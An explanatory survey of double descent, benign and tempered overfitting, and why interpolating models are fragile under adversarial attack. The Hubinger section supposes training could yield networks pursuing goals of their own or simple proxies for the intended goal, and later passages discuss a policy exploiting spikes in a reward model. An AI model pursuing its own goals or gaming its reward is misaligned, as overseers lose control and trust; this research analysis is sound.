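In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and the rest from a small pool of repeated ones, so the models could not interpolate the whole training set. Held-out loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. That run did no better than a run without repetition would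 have done with two-thirds of the compute. Fewer repeats of a larger pool or more repeats of a smaller one did less damage. A linear regression with duplicated examples and missing features produces the same kind of peak, so the peak need not be specific to language models.

Only one of these language experiments went past the interpolation threshold. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained two types of text model for up to 50 epochs on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Test loss peaked as the models grew, then stayed high with no pronounced second fall. They identified the threshold by the peak in test loss, which is weaker evidence of interpolation than zero training error. As in the image experiments, early stopping removed the peak.

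Fitting every label does not guarantee a second descent in image classifiers either. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. All three eventually fitted the clean and the wrong labels about equally well. Test loss fell a second time only in the seven-layer network, starting around epoch 7,000, although the other two trained for a million epochs. Kubo and colleagues also found that images with wrong labels came to produce different internal signals from correctly labelled images of the same class. They suggest that this separation lets a network memorise the wrong labels without harming its other predictions. Separation cannot be the whole explanation, because it was about as strong in the five-layer network as in the seven-layer one.

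### A harmful form in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, developers add noise to real images and have a network predict what they added. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that very large networks overfit harmfully on this task, even though it is a regression problem, where one might expect their overfitting to be harmless.

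Training normally draws fresh noise each time an image comes up, so there is no fixed set of targets to fit. Urfin and colleagues instead fixed the number of noise draws per image and trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters. In one experiment they used 2,048 small pictures of faces with eight noise draws each. As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak where the network could first fit all its targets, and fell again. But it levelled off above its first minimum, so the best network was too small to fit all its targets. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters matched the number of pixel values to predict, about 17 million (2,048 × 8 × 1,024).

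This happens because training approaches a solution that memorises the training images. Several noisy copies of an image form a cluster around it, and the best way to predict the noise in all the clusters is to learn their centres, which are the images themselves. As the networks grow past the threshold, the variance falls as it does in regression, but the bias rises because the average network gets closer to memorisation and further from the true distribution of faces. In a simplified model, the overfitting was benign with one noise draw per image but already harmful with two.

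Two well-known diffusion models used about 2,000 draws per image. At that rate, the rule above would put the threshold for 2,048 images at around 4 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues therefore think that diffusion models in practice are on the rising stretch before the peak and do not reach interpolation. Early stopping removed both the peak and the plateau in the experiments, and a tuned ridge penalty did so in the simplified model. With either method, the largest models had the lowest test loss. The image experiments used a single dataset of 32-by-32 grey pictures, so the effect may differ at full scale.

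### Are larger networks simpler?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) interpreted the experiments more generally in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. Training methods such as SGD favour some solutions over others, even among those that fit the data equally well. This tendency has no effect at the threshold, but it can affect which of the many exact fits a larger network learns. Hubinger reasoned that if the larger network generalises better, the tendency must be a good one, and that it probably favours simplicity.

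In a follow-up post, Hubinger concluded that larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones. Hubinger meant simpler by some measure of "essential complexity" that leaves out the irrelevant noise in trained weights, not by parameter count or by the length of the shortest program that computes the network exactly, which would include that noise. The conclusion matters for AI safety because a search procedure can be a compact way of handling many different situations, so a training method that favours compact solutions may produce networks that search for ways to achieve goals of their own. Hubinger also warned that such a method would favour simple proxies for the intended goal.

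Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that double descent appears only in networks trained far longer than necessary, and that with early stopping, performance improves steadily with size. Hubinger accepted this but thought the experiments still helped to explain why larger networks are better. The commenter objected to the idea that networks suddenly switch, at the threshold, from gaining flexibility to gaining better tendencies, since both could improve gradually over the whole range of sizes.

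Hubinger had argued that larger networks are simpler because double descent is real. Another commenter replied that one could just as well start from the belief that larger networks are more complex and conclude that something odd is going on in double descent. This commenter accepted that the effect is real in some situations, but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones, and expected powerful AI systems to stay well below the threshold. Scaling curves have so far supported this view for language models trained on a single pass through their text.

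The diffusion results show another gap in Hubinger's argument. Training on those images still favours a particular kind of exact fit, and larger networks come closer to it but generalise worse. A network can therefore match the tendencies of its training method without generalising well. When a network does both, calling it "simple" adds little unless someone can measure simplicity without looking at test error.

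### Smoothness, description length and scale

A third commenter suggested avoiding the word "simple", because people in machine learning use it for at least two properties. One is smoothness, commonly measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. The other is description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description. A tall square wave has a short description, since its height and period are enough to draw it, but it is not smooth, because it jumps from bottom to top. The commenter's opposite example is a random walk, which moves only a little at each step but takes a long description, because every step has to be listed.

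Common techniques also affect smoothness and description length differently. Penalising the squares of the weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description. Quantisation shortens the description by rounding the weights to fewer digits. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32, for example, cuts the file to an eighth of its size but leaves the function nearly the same, so the network is no smoother. The commenter used this difference to argue against Hubinger's worry about goal-directed networks, since SGD could favour smooth functions without favouring compact search procedures.

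The size of the weights, or norm, is another measure of simplicity, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a blog post about their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a few noisy points from a cubic curve. Like Sohl-Dickstein's largest model, the fitted curve passed through every point without swinging wildly in between. A reader noticed that the result depended on the polynomial's building blocks, which were Legendre polynomials, a standard family whose members get smaller as the degree rises. A degree-1,000 term therefore needs a much larger coefficient than a degree-1 term to have the same overall effect, and adds 667 times as much to the sum of squared coefficients. So the minimum-norm solution avoided high degrees almost automatically.

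When the reader rescaled the terms to equal size, the minimum-norm solution overfitted badly. The researchers checked and agreed that the choice of scale mattered, although at degree 10,000 they found a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes, which still had a much lower test error than a polynomial of degree 20. Both versions used the same polynomials and chose the exact fit with the smallest norm, but the scale of the terms determined which fit that was.

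### Soft preferences and a guarantee from file size

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory. Statisticians used to prevent overfitting by restricting what a model could represent, for example by allowing only straight lines and parabolas. Wilson instead recommends a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. The running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so it uses high-degree terms only where the data require them. On three regression problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a parabola and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

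Such a model of degree 150 can fit even pure noise exactly, yet it gives sensible curves on structured data. Wilson also reproduces double descent in a linear model with random features. Its second descent closely follows a fall in effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. This measure is similar to the effective parameters of Curth and colleagues.

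For a formal account, Wilson uses a type of bound that is decades old. For error rates between 0 and 1 it is:

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained network, given its architecture. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file of the network gives an upper limit. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network that compresses well gets a good guarantee.

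With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees a test error within 10 percentage points of the training error only if the network can be compressed to about 180 bytes. One of the CNNs in the 2019 experiments has 1.56 million parameters. Storing each one in 32 bits would give a margin of 18.6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Wilson reports that compression has nevertheless produced informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

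If 20% of 50,000 training labels are randomly replaced with wrong ones, it takes about 68,000 bits to record which images are mislabelled and which wrong class each was given. A network that reproduces all the labels must contain that information, so for nearly every noise pattern its description is at least about this long. The margin in the bound is then at least 0.69, whereas a perfect classifier would disagree with only 20% of equally noisy test labels. The bound is therefore compatible with benign overfitting but too loose to predict it here. The minimum description length also limits what Hubinger's claim can mean if "simple" refers to description length. For these noise patterns, no exact fit can have a description shorter than about 68,000 bits, but a network whose training stops before it memorises the noise can.

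### Averaging instead of choosing one fit

One commenter on Hubinger's follow-up asked whether double descent would appear if one averaged over all plausible networks instead of using the single one that SGD returns. Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested this in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. Universal compression is the study of how compactly one can encode data without knowing which model in a class produced it. It applies to prediction because encoding an event that had predicted probability q takes −log q nats, which is also the usual test loss for classifiers.

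They prove that the excess test loss of the best-fitting model is at most the sum of four terms. The first compares how this model does on the real data with how it would do if the data came from the closest distribution that the class can represent. The second, called batch regret, is the smallest worst-case extra loss that a predictor can achieve without knowing the right parameters. The third is the increase in worst-case loss from using a particular prior, a set of initial probabilities for the parameters. The last is the extra loss from using one best-fitting model instead of averaging over models in proportion to their probability given the data.

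Batch regret never falls as the class of models grows, so it cannot produce the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the last term does. They trained CNNs of different widths on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one. This makes the first term zero, because any of the networks can represent the true probability of one in ten for each class. The networks trained with SGD reached interpolation, and their test loss peaked near that point. At width 14 it was 8.659 nats, equivalent to giving the actual label a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800. An approximate Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303 nats, the same as guessing uniformly, and no pronounced peak at any width. With 20% label noise, the average again had no pronounced peak.

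Averaging alone does not account for all of this. Averaging 16 ordinary networks trained on random labels shrank the peak but did not remove it. The approximate Bayesian method also uses an explicit prior, which acts as a regulariser, and adds noise during training to sample many plausible settings of the weights. The theory leaves room for other causes because it gives only an upper limit, and its terms were not measured separately for the CNNs. Still, Yang and colleagues also reduced late overfitting by averaging, and in the 2019 experiments averaging five networks helped most near the threshold. The peak seems to come largely from relying on a single exact fit when the data allow almost no others.

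This account attributes the peak to the way people turn a class of networks into a prediction, and it does not depend on larger networks being simpler. It is still compatible with Hubinger's view that training favours certain exact fits.

### Which kind of simplicity reduces overfitting

Having fewer parameters does not reliably reduce overfitting. Past the threshold, a narrower network can easily do worse than a wider one. With early stopping or a tuned penalty, larger networks usually do at least as well as smaller ones. A smaller network can still be the better choice without regularisation, as with the diffusion models, but that is a reason to regularise before cutting parameters.

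The rule still holds as a preference among solutions, weighed against how well they fit. Ridge penalties, early stopping and Wilson's degree-dependent penalty all work this way. The preference has to suit the data, and a preference for small norms may not, because rescaling the features changes which solutions have small norms. A network that fits its training data and compresses to a short description is guaranteed a low test error, even without held-out data to check it, but a network that compresses badly may still predict well.

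These results all concern average error on fresh inputs, for which smoothness is only one of several possible preferences. Smoothness matters more when something is searching for errors, and there it can conflict with a low parameter count, because under the law of robustness a smooth exact fit to noisy data needs far more parameters than examples. Smoothness can also conflict with a short description. A reward shaped like the tall square wave would take one line to write down, but a tiny change to an output could move its score from the bottom of the wave to the top. Rounding a reward model's weights would shorten its description but leave such jumps in place.

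## Benign overfitting in linear regression, with and without an attacker

When all features have equal variance, a regression with far more features than examples is barely affected by label noise, but it also loses almost all of the signal. Benign overfitting must also preserve the signal, which requires features with unequal variance.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that overfitting is benign only when the inputs have a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and a very large number of low-variance directions, where the minimum-norm solution can put the noise.

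### Counting the weak directions

Any distribution of inputs has a set of perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary without correlation. Call the variances along them v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. Bartlett and colleagues treat the first k directions as strong and the rest as weak, and they measure the number of weak directions with two "effective ranks":

- rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁
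- Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If m weak directions have equal variance, both ranks equal m. Unequal variances lower both ranks, and usually lower r more. For example, if the weak variances are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, r is 2 and R is 3.2.

The split comes at the smallest k for which rₖ is at least b times n, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant above 1. The noise cost is the expected error that label noise in the training set adds on fresh inputs. It is of order

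s² (k/n + n/Rₖ)

where s² is the noise variance. "Of order" means that the theorem bounds the cost from above and below by constant multiples of this expression. The term k/n is the ordinary price of estimating k weights from n examples. The term n/Rₖ is the price of putting noise in the weak directions, and it is small if there are effectively far more of them than examples. If no k well below n meets the condition, the noise costs at least a fixed fraction of s².

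When r₀ is below n, the separate loss term for the signal is at most a constant times v₁√(r₀/n) times the squared length of the true weight vector. Since r₀ is the total variance divided by the largest variance, v₁, √(r₀/n) is small only if the total variance is small compared with n times v₁.

These requirements conflict, because R is large only if the weak variances fall slowly, while their sum has to stay small. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, very few rates of decay meet both requirements. Variances proportional to 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) allow benign overfitting, but variances proportional to 1/i^1.1 do not. Many more rates work if the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. The variances can then fall exponentially, as long as every direction also has the same small extra variance, for example from measurement noise in the features.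 Bartlett and colleagues consider this the typical case.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent variables, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. It also depends on measuring the weights by their sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other norms and finds that, for some of them, the results can be very different for normally distributed data than for other data.

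### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

In the typical case of Bartlett and colleagues, the number of directions outgrows the number of examples. More often, the kind of data stays the same and people collect more of it. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, asked what happens to test error in that situation, and sorted learning methods into three classes:

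- **Benign:** test error approaches the lowest value that any method could reach.
- **Tempered:** test error settles at a higher value, but still a finite one (in classification, one better than guessing).
- **Catastrophic:** test error grows without limit, or reaches the level of guessing in classification.

Overfitting is tempered in single-nearest-neighbour prediction, because the excess error converges to the noise variance. It is catastrophic in unpenalised regression at the interpolation threshold.

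Most of Mallinar and colleagues' theory concerns kernel regression, which predicts from a new input's similarity to each training input. It is equivalent to linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features. If the feature variances fall as 1/i^α with α above 1, and there is no penalty, the test error tends to α s², where s² is the noise variance, so the excess is (α − 1) s². They derived this from an approximation used in statistical physics, and their simulations agreed closely. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice whose similarity falls off exponentially with distance, the excess on d-dimensional data is s²/d, which is the full noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten dimensions. Infinitely wide networks with the standard ReLU activation have the same rate of decay as the Laplace kernel. The Gaussian kernel, which produces much smoother functions, is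 catastrophic. A fixed ridge penalty makes all of these kernels benign.

Mallinar and colleagues found that real networks showed tempered overfitting when trained to fit every label, and came close to benign overfitting when training stopped early. They found this in image classifiers and in a much simpler regression task, where the labels had mean 1 and variance 1 whatever the input. In the regression, the network quickly learned to predict 1. Then it began to fit the noise, and its test error rose and levelled off at a value that more data did not reduce. They used datasets of at most moderate size, and left open whether networks on other tasks might overfit benignly or catastrophically.

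A model that fits its training data exactly contains all the training noise, whatever type of overfitting it shows. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), benign and tempered models store the same number of bits of noise and differ only in how much of it affects predictions at fresh inputs. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can use the training inputs, where the model reproduces the noise.

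### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions of variance 1, and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. The following calculation applies the theorem to this case, which is not from the paper, and sets the theorem's unspecified multiplying constants to 1.

The weak directions have a total variance of 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. Splitting after the tenth direction gives r₁₀ = 10/0.0001 = 100,000, which is 100 times n. Splitting one direction earlier gives only r₉ = (1 + 10)/1 = 11. So k is 10, as long as b is no more than 100. The other rank is R₁₀ = 10²/(100,000 × 0.0001²) = 100,000, and the noise cost is

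s² (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02 s²

The overfitting is therefore benign. A direct calculation gives the same figure and shows that the solution fits the noise using the weak directions. Each training input's component in these directions has a squared length of about 10, and the components of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of typically 0.03. To reproduce noise of size e in one label, the minimum-norm solution adds e/10 times that input's weak component to the weights. This changes the prediction for that input by e, and for any other input by only about 0.003e.

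On a fresh input, 1,000 of these small changes add up with random signs, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.01 s². Estimating the ten strong weights from 1,000 examples adds another 0.01 s². If the signal lies in the strong directions, the fit keeps nearly all of it, because those weights shrink by only about 1%.

The weights themselves are another matter. Each correction has a squared length of e²/10, and the 1,000 corrections are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

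1,000 × s²/10 = 100 s²

The noise alone therefore gives the weight vector a length of about 10s. Moving an input by a distance a along that vector changes the prediction by a times the vector's length. A move of 0.1 therefore changes the prediction by s. That is a squared error of s², fifty times the error that fitting the noise adds when inputs are not moved. The typical input has a length of √(10 + 10), or about 4.5, so the move is only about 2% of the input's length. A move of the same size in a random direction would change the prediction by only about 0.003s.

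### The same weak directions make the model fragile

The worked example is a case of a general result. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the minimum-norm solution under the conditions that make its overfitting benign. They compare the prediction at the moved input with the true value at the original one. If W is the length of the weight vector and e is the model's error before the move, the worst squared error within distance a is

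a²W² + 2aW|e| + e²

The adversarial risk is the average of this quantity. They prove that as the number of examples grows, the excess standard risk goes to zero, but the adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed distance a, however small.

The example shows why. If the weak directions have total variance T, fitting the noise takes a squared weight length of at least order n s²/T. But T has to be small compared with n, or the model loses the signal. So the condition that protects the signal also makes the weight vector long. The proof requires the noise variance s² not to shrink as fast as T/n.

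Hao and Zhang attribute the fragility to noise. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weight vector onto the span of the training data, so it can't be longer than the true vector. They also point out that their result disproves a natural conjecture from work on smooth interpolation that having many more parameters than training points would make a benign fit robust. The worked example has about 100 parameters per training point, and its predictions still change steeply.

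A ridge penalty shortens the weight vector, which should reduce the adversarial risk, but it can also raise the standard risk. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the standard risk worse than that of the unpenalised fit by a factor that grows without limit. Both standard risks may still go to zero, but the penalised one does so more slowly. The conditions require the feature variances and the true weights to fall off slowly, so there is no clear point at which to stop including directions.

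The worked example avoids this trade-off because all its signal can lie in ten directions. The table continues the calculation with a noise variance of 1 and true weights that lie entirely in the strong directions and have a squared length of 5. The ridge penalty strength λ is 0.04.

| Model | Excess error on fresh inputs | Adversarial risk, moves up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm exact fit | 0.02 | 1.30 |
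| Ridge regression | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Least squares on the 10 strong directions | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| True function | 0 | 0.05 |

The ridge penalty leaves about 80% of each label's noise unfitted, which reduces the adversarial risk by nearly nine-tenths. The ridge fit and the exact fit have the same average error to two decimal places, so they could not be told apart by their error on a test set. Dropping the weak directions altogether works even better, but it requires knowing which directions matter, like the "prescient" choice of features in Belkin, Hsu and Xu's analysis.

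In classification, a model that fits its training data exactly can still resist attacks. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs can reach near-optimal standard and adversarial risk when the attacks are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem because Chen's result applies when label noise is low.

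### Fragility without noise

Fitting the data exactly is not always the best choice against an attacker, even when the data contain no noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) analysed regression with normally distributed features of equal variance and perfectly correct labels. Their attacker may move an input only in directions that leave the true value unchanged, so any change in the prediction is a mistake.

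The model's error has two parts. The parallel error is the shortfall in the weight along the true direction, and the orthogonal error is the weight the model wrongly places in other directions. The standard risk counts the squares of both equally. Under attack, the orthogonal error counts for more, because the attacker can move inputs only in those other directions. A ridge penalty reduces the orthogonal error faster than it increases the parallel error, so some penalty always improves the adversarial risk in this setting, even far beyond the interpolation threshold. The best penalty for the adversarial risk gets stronger as the number of features per example rises. For the standard risk with noiseless labels, the best penalty is zero.

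With eight times as many features as training examples, true weights of length 1 and an attacker who can move each input by up to 0.4, their formula gives the unpenalised fit a standard risk of 0.875 and an adversarial risk of about 1.09. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1 in both cases, so the unpenalised fit does slightly better than that on fresh inputs but slightly worse under attack.

This does not contradict Hao and Zhang, who call a noiseless fit robust because its weight vector stays bounded. The harm that Donhauser and colleagues describe is limited, whereas noise can increase the adversarial risk without limit. Their result also covers shifts in the average input, because a model that withstands these attacks on single inputs also withstands an average shift of the same size, again in directions that do not affect the true value. Such a shift is closer to what happens when a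 policy changes its whole distribution of outputs.

### Spikes around noisy examples

In a linear model, fitting the noise makes the prediction steeper everywhere. A nonlinear model can confine the damage to the neighbourhood of each noisy example, and in low dimensions overfitting is benign only if it does. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Mind the spikes* for a broad class of kernel methods on data of fixed dimension. If the fitted function is smooth, matching one noisy label shifts the predictions away from the true function in a region around that example. With n training examples, each region takes up about 1/n of the space, so together they cover a fixed share of it and more data never removes the error. To avoid this, the fitted function must return to the true one within a much shorter distance, which requires large derivatives.

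Haas and colleagues built models that fit noisy data and still predict well. They added a very narrow kernel with a small weight to an ordinary one. The ordinary kernel learns the signal, and the narrow one adds a spike at each training input to fit the noise. They got the same result with neural networks on low-dimensional data by adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the activation function.

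An attacker who can move an input onto a spike gets the full error. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, turned this observation into a lower bound that holds for every interpolating method, whatever its architecture or training. It also covers near-interpolation, in which the model matches every training label to within a tolerance t. For inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube, the best worst-case adversarial risk that such a model can guarantee is, up to constant factors, the sum of three parts:

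- a², because the true function itself can change over the attack distance a (for functions with at least one bounded derivative);
- n^(−2β/(2β + d)), the usual error from limited data, where β measures how smooth the true function is;
- the average, over fresh inputs, of the largest value of (|noise| − t)² among the training examples within distance a, counting only noise larger than t.

Only the last part comes from interpolation. To prove it, suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so each training label is pure noise. The model's prediction at each training input must be within t of that noise. If a training input is within the attacker's reach, the attacker can move the test input there and cause an error of at least |noise| − t. If several are within reach, the attacker can choose the one whose label has the largest |noise|.

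The number of examples in reach is roughly n aᵈ. If the model fits normally distributed noise exactly, the extra risk is about proportional to this number while the number is well below one. Once the number reaches one, the extra risk no longer goes to zero as the data grow. When the number is large compared with log n, the extra risk grows like log(n aᵈ), and the model eventually does worse than always predicting zero.

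More data can make an interpolating model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". At a fixed attack distance, each new example can add another spike within the attacker's reach. Without interpolation, more data would never increase the lowest achievable risk.

Fitting the labels slightly less closely does not solve the problem. If t stays bounded as the data grow, the damage is of the same order as for an exact fit. To remove it for every attack distance, t has to grow at least in proportion to √(log n). The largest noise value in the sample grows at the same rate, so the fit has to be loose enough to leave even the most extreme labels unfitted. For 1,000 examples, the largest noise value is typically about 3.4 standard deviations.

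High dimension weakens this effect because examples are further apart. Ignoring constants, an attack must move an input an average of 0.001 to reach the nearest of 1,000 examples in one dimension, 0.1 in three and 0.5 in ten. But high dimension does not protect against the steepness that Hao and Zhang analyse. In the worked example, which has 100,010 directions, two inputs are typically 6.3 apart, so a move of 0.1 is far too small to reach a training input, yet it still causes an error of s.

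### Simulations and a dataset of cars

Peng and Yang tested several methods on 80 points from a cubic curve, with inputs between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions, without an attack and under an attack with moves of up to 0.05.

| Method | No attack | Moves up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
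| Same, forced to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact fit with a singular kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second method uses the same curve as the first and changes its value only at the training inputs. A fresh input is almost never one of these, so the average error is identical, but the error under attack is three times as large. The singular kernel is a more natural example of the same result. Its weight on a training example becomes infinite as the input approaches that example, which forces an exact fit. In theory it achieves the best possible rate of improvement on fresh inputs, but here it came close to the local polynomial only when there was no attack. The figures for the network varied widely between repetitions.

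The curse of sample size appeared on a different curve, with attacker moves of up to 0.1. As the number of examples rose from 80 to 300, the singular kernel's error rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while the local polynomial's error fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 of the 392 cars in the dataset. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its error on the remaining cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attacker could move the inputs, which were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by up to 0.1, the error more than doubled over the same epochs, from 1.313 to 3.042. The lowest median error came at epoch 30 without an attack and at epoch 20 with one, so stopping when ordinary held-out error is lowest tends to be too late for robustness. With all seven predictors, both kinds of error were lower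 and the attack made less difference, as the theory predicts for higher dimensions.

### Very wide networks

The lower bound applies to any network that interpolates, but it leaves open whether ordinary training could produce a robust network by stopping before interpolation. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) answers this question for networks so wide that training hardly changes any single weight. Such a network behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

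With a suitable stopping time, these networks achieve the best possible rate for the adversarial risk, without the extra risk that interpolation adds. If training continues until the network fits every label, the adversarial risk grows at least in proportion to log(n aᵈ), provided the number of examples within the attacker's reach keeps growing. Hou and colleagues prove that this harm begins after a finite training time, before the fit is exact. They also analyse a spiky kernel, adapted from Haas and colleagues, whose standard risk approaches the optimum while its adversarial risk grows without limit in the same way.

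In their simulations, adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued, both on artificial data with one and five dimensions and on medical data from diabetes patients. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. At the best stopping time, the fitted curve was smooth and close to the true one, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy points.

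One possible repair is to keep the spiky model unchanged and smooth its output. Hou and colleagues evaluated the model at many randomly shifted copies of each input, discarded the most extreme predictions and averaged the rest. This kept the adversarial risk stable in one dimension, where most of the shifted copies fall outside any given spike, but it performed poorly on the five-dimensional and medical data.

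Their theorems assume a fixed dimension and a kernel that does not change during training. Networks of ordinary width learn new features as they train, and the theorems do not show whether learning features would make these networks more or less robust.

### How far an optimiser can reach

A test set can easily miss a spike. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples in a three-dimensional unit cube, using the spiky kernel that Hou and colleagues analyse. The spikes are about 0.001 wide, and a random input has about a four-in-a-million chance of landing within that distance of a training example, so a test set of 10,000 inputs would probably miss every spike. About half of the spikes make the predicted score too high, and an optimiser that can search for high predictions may find one of them.

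The theorems assume an attacker who always finds the worst point within reach, which a real optimiser may not do. Someone with a copy of the training set could go straight to the noisiest examples. An optimiser that follows the slope of the prediction could detect a spike only from close by, and could never detect a change made at a single point, such as the one in Peng and Yang's second method. Random sampling would need hundreds of thousands of draws to hit a spike in the three-dimensional case. Wider spikes are easier to find, but they also raise the average error, so a test set is more likely to reveal them.

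In the linear example the slope is the same everywhere, so there is nothing hidden for an optimiser to find. With the values used in the first table, moving an input by 0.1 in the exact fit's steepest direction raises that fit's prediction by about 1.02 but the true value by only 0.05. Moving it by 0.1 in the ridge fit's steepest direction raises that fit's prediction by 0.29 and the true value by 0.16. Optimising the exact fit therefore improves the true value very little, though it does not lower it. The two models have the same average error on fresh inputs, so that error is a poor guide to which one is safer to optimise.

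How the optimiser searches matters as much as how far it can move. The best of a million random moves of length 0.1 would change the exact fit's prediction by about 0.015s, compared with s for a single move along the weight vector. Drawing 1,000 fresh inputs and picking the most overestimated one gives an error of about 0.46s. Best-of-n would therefore do far less damage here than an optimiser that can follow the gradient. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If they were heavy-tailed, sampling would find much larger errors.

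The optimiser must also be able to make the move. The steepest direction in the example changes 100,000 weak features at once, each by a tiny, specific amount. An attacker who controls every feature can do that, but a policy that writes text controls a reward model's internal features only through its choice of words, and there may be no sentence that produces the required combination. Spikes at training examples are easier to reach if the outputs people compared came from the policy's starting distribution, because the policy can already produce something close to them.

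On the other hand, considering only small moves may understate the danger, since training can take a policy much further. Peng and Yang's attacker always stays inside the cube the training inputs were drawn from, so their bound does not cover errors outside it.

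## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels and against attacks

The theorems on adversarial risk cover linear regression, kernel methods and extremely wide networks. Experiments on ordinary image classifiers show a similar gap between average error and error under attack. They also show that networks trained to resist attacks overfit in a way that early stopping prevents but extra width does not.

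An attack on a classifier changes an image slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make the network misclassify it. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. Most of the experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that increase the network's error and pulls the image back whenever it crosses the limit. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack. PGD can miss the most damaging change within the limit, so the true adversarial risk may be higher than the measured robust error.

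### Memorising wrong labels

In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues trained networks on deliberately mislabelled images. For their simplest task, they took one 0 and one 1 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. They flipped a chosen fraction of the labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers, and attacked it using 400 PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 64/255.

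When the pixel noise was weak, all the examples of a digit looked alike, so the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both its ordinary and robust error stayed low. When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, the network used it to tell the examples apart and fitted every label. Its ordinary test error then stayed close to zero over a range of noise rates, while its robust error jumped.

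Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result on the full MNIST dataset, where they gave random labels to a varying fraction of the images and trained a convolutional network for 60 epochs. As that fraction increased, robust error rose sharply and ordinary error rose much more slowly.

In the toy task, most successful attacks moved an image close to mislabelled examples in the network's last internal layer. The network had learned the correctly labelled examples by iteration 20 but did not finish memorising the mislabelled ones until about iteration 160. Attacks succeeded much less often at iteration 20, so stopping training early would have made the network more robust.

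Sanyal and colleagues also prove that any classifier that fits every label becomes vulnerable once the data are dense enough. Suppose that a number of balls of radius r cover the inputs, that they are about equally likely, and that all the inputs in a ball belong to the same class. With enough data, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. Every other input in the ball is within 2r of that example, so an attacker with that reach can always cause an error. For 100 balls and 1% wrong labels, the theorem needs about 76,000 examples to guarantee this with 95% confidence:

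(100/0.01) × ln(100/0.05) ≈ 76,000

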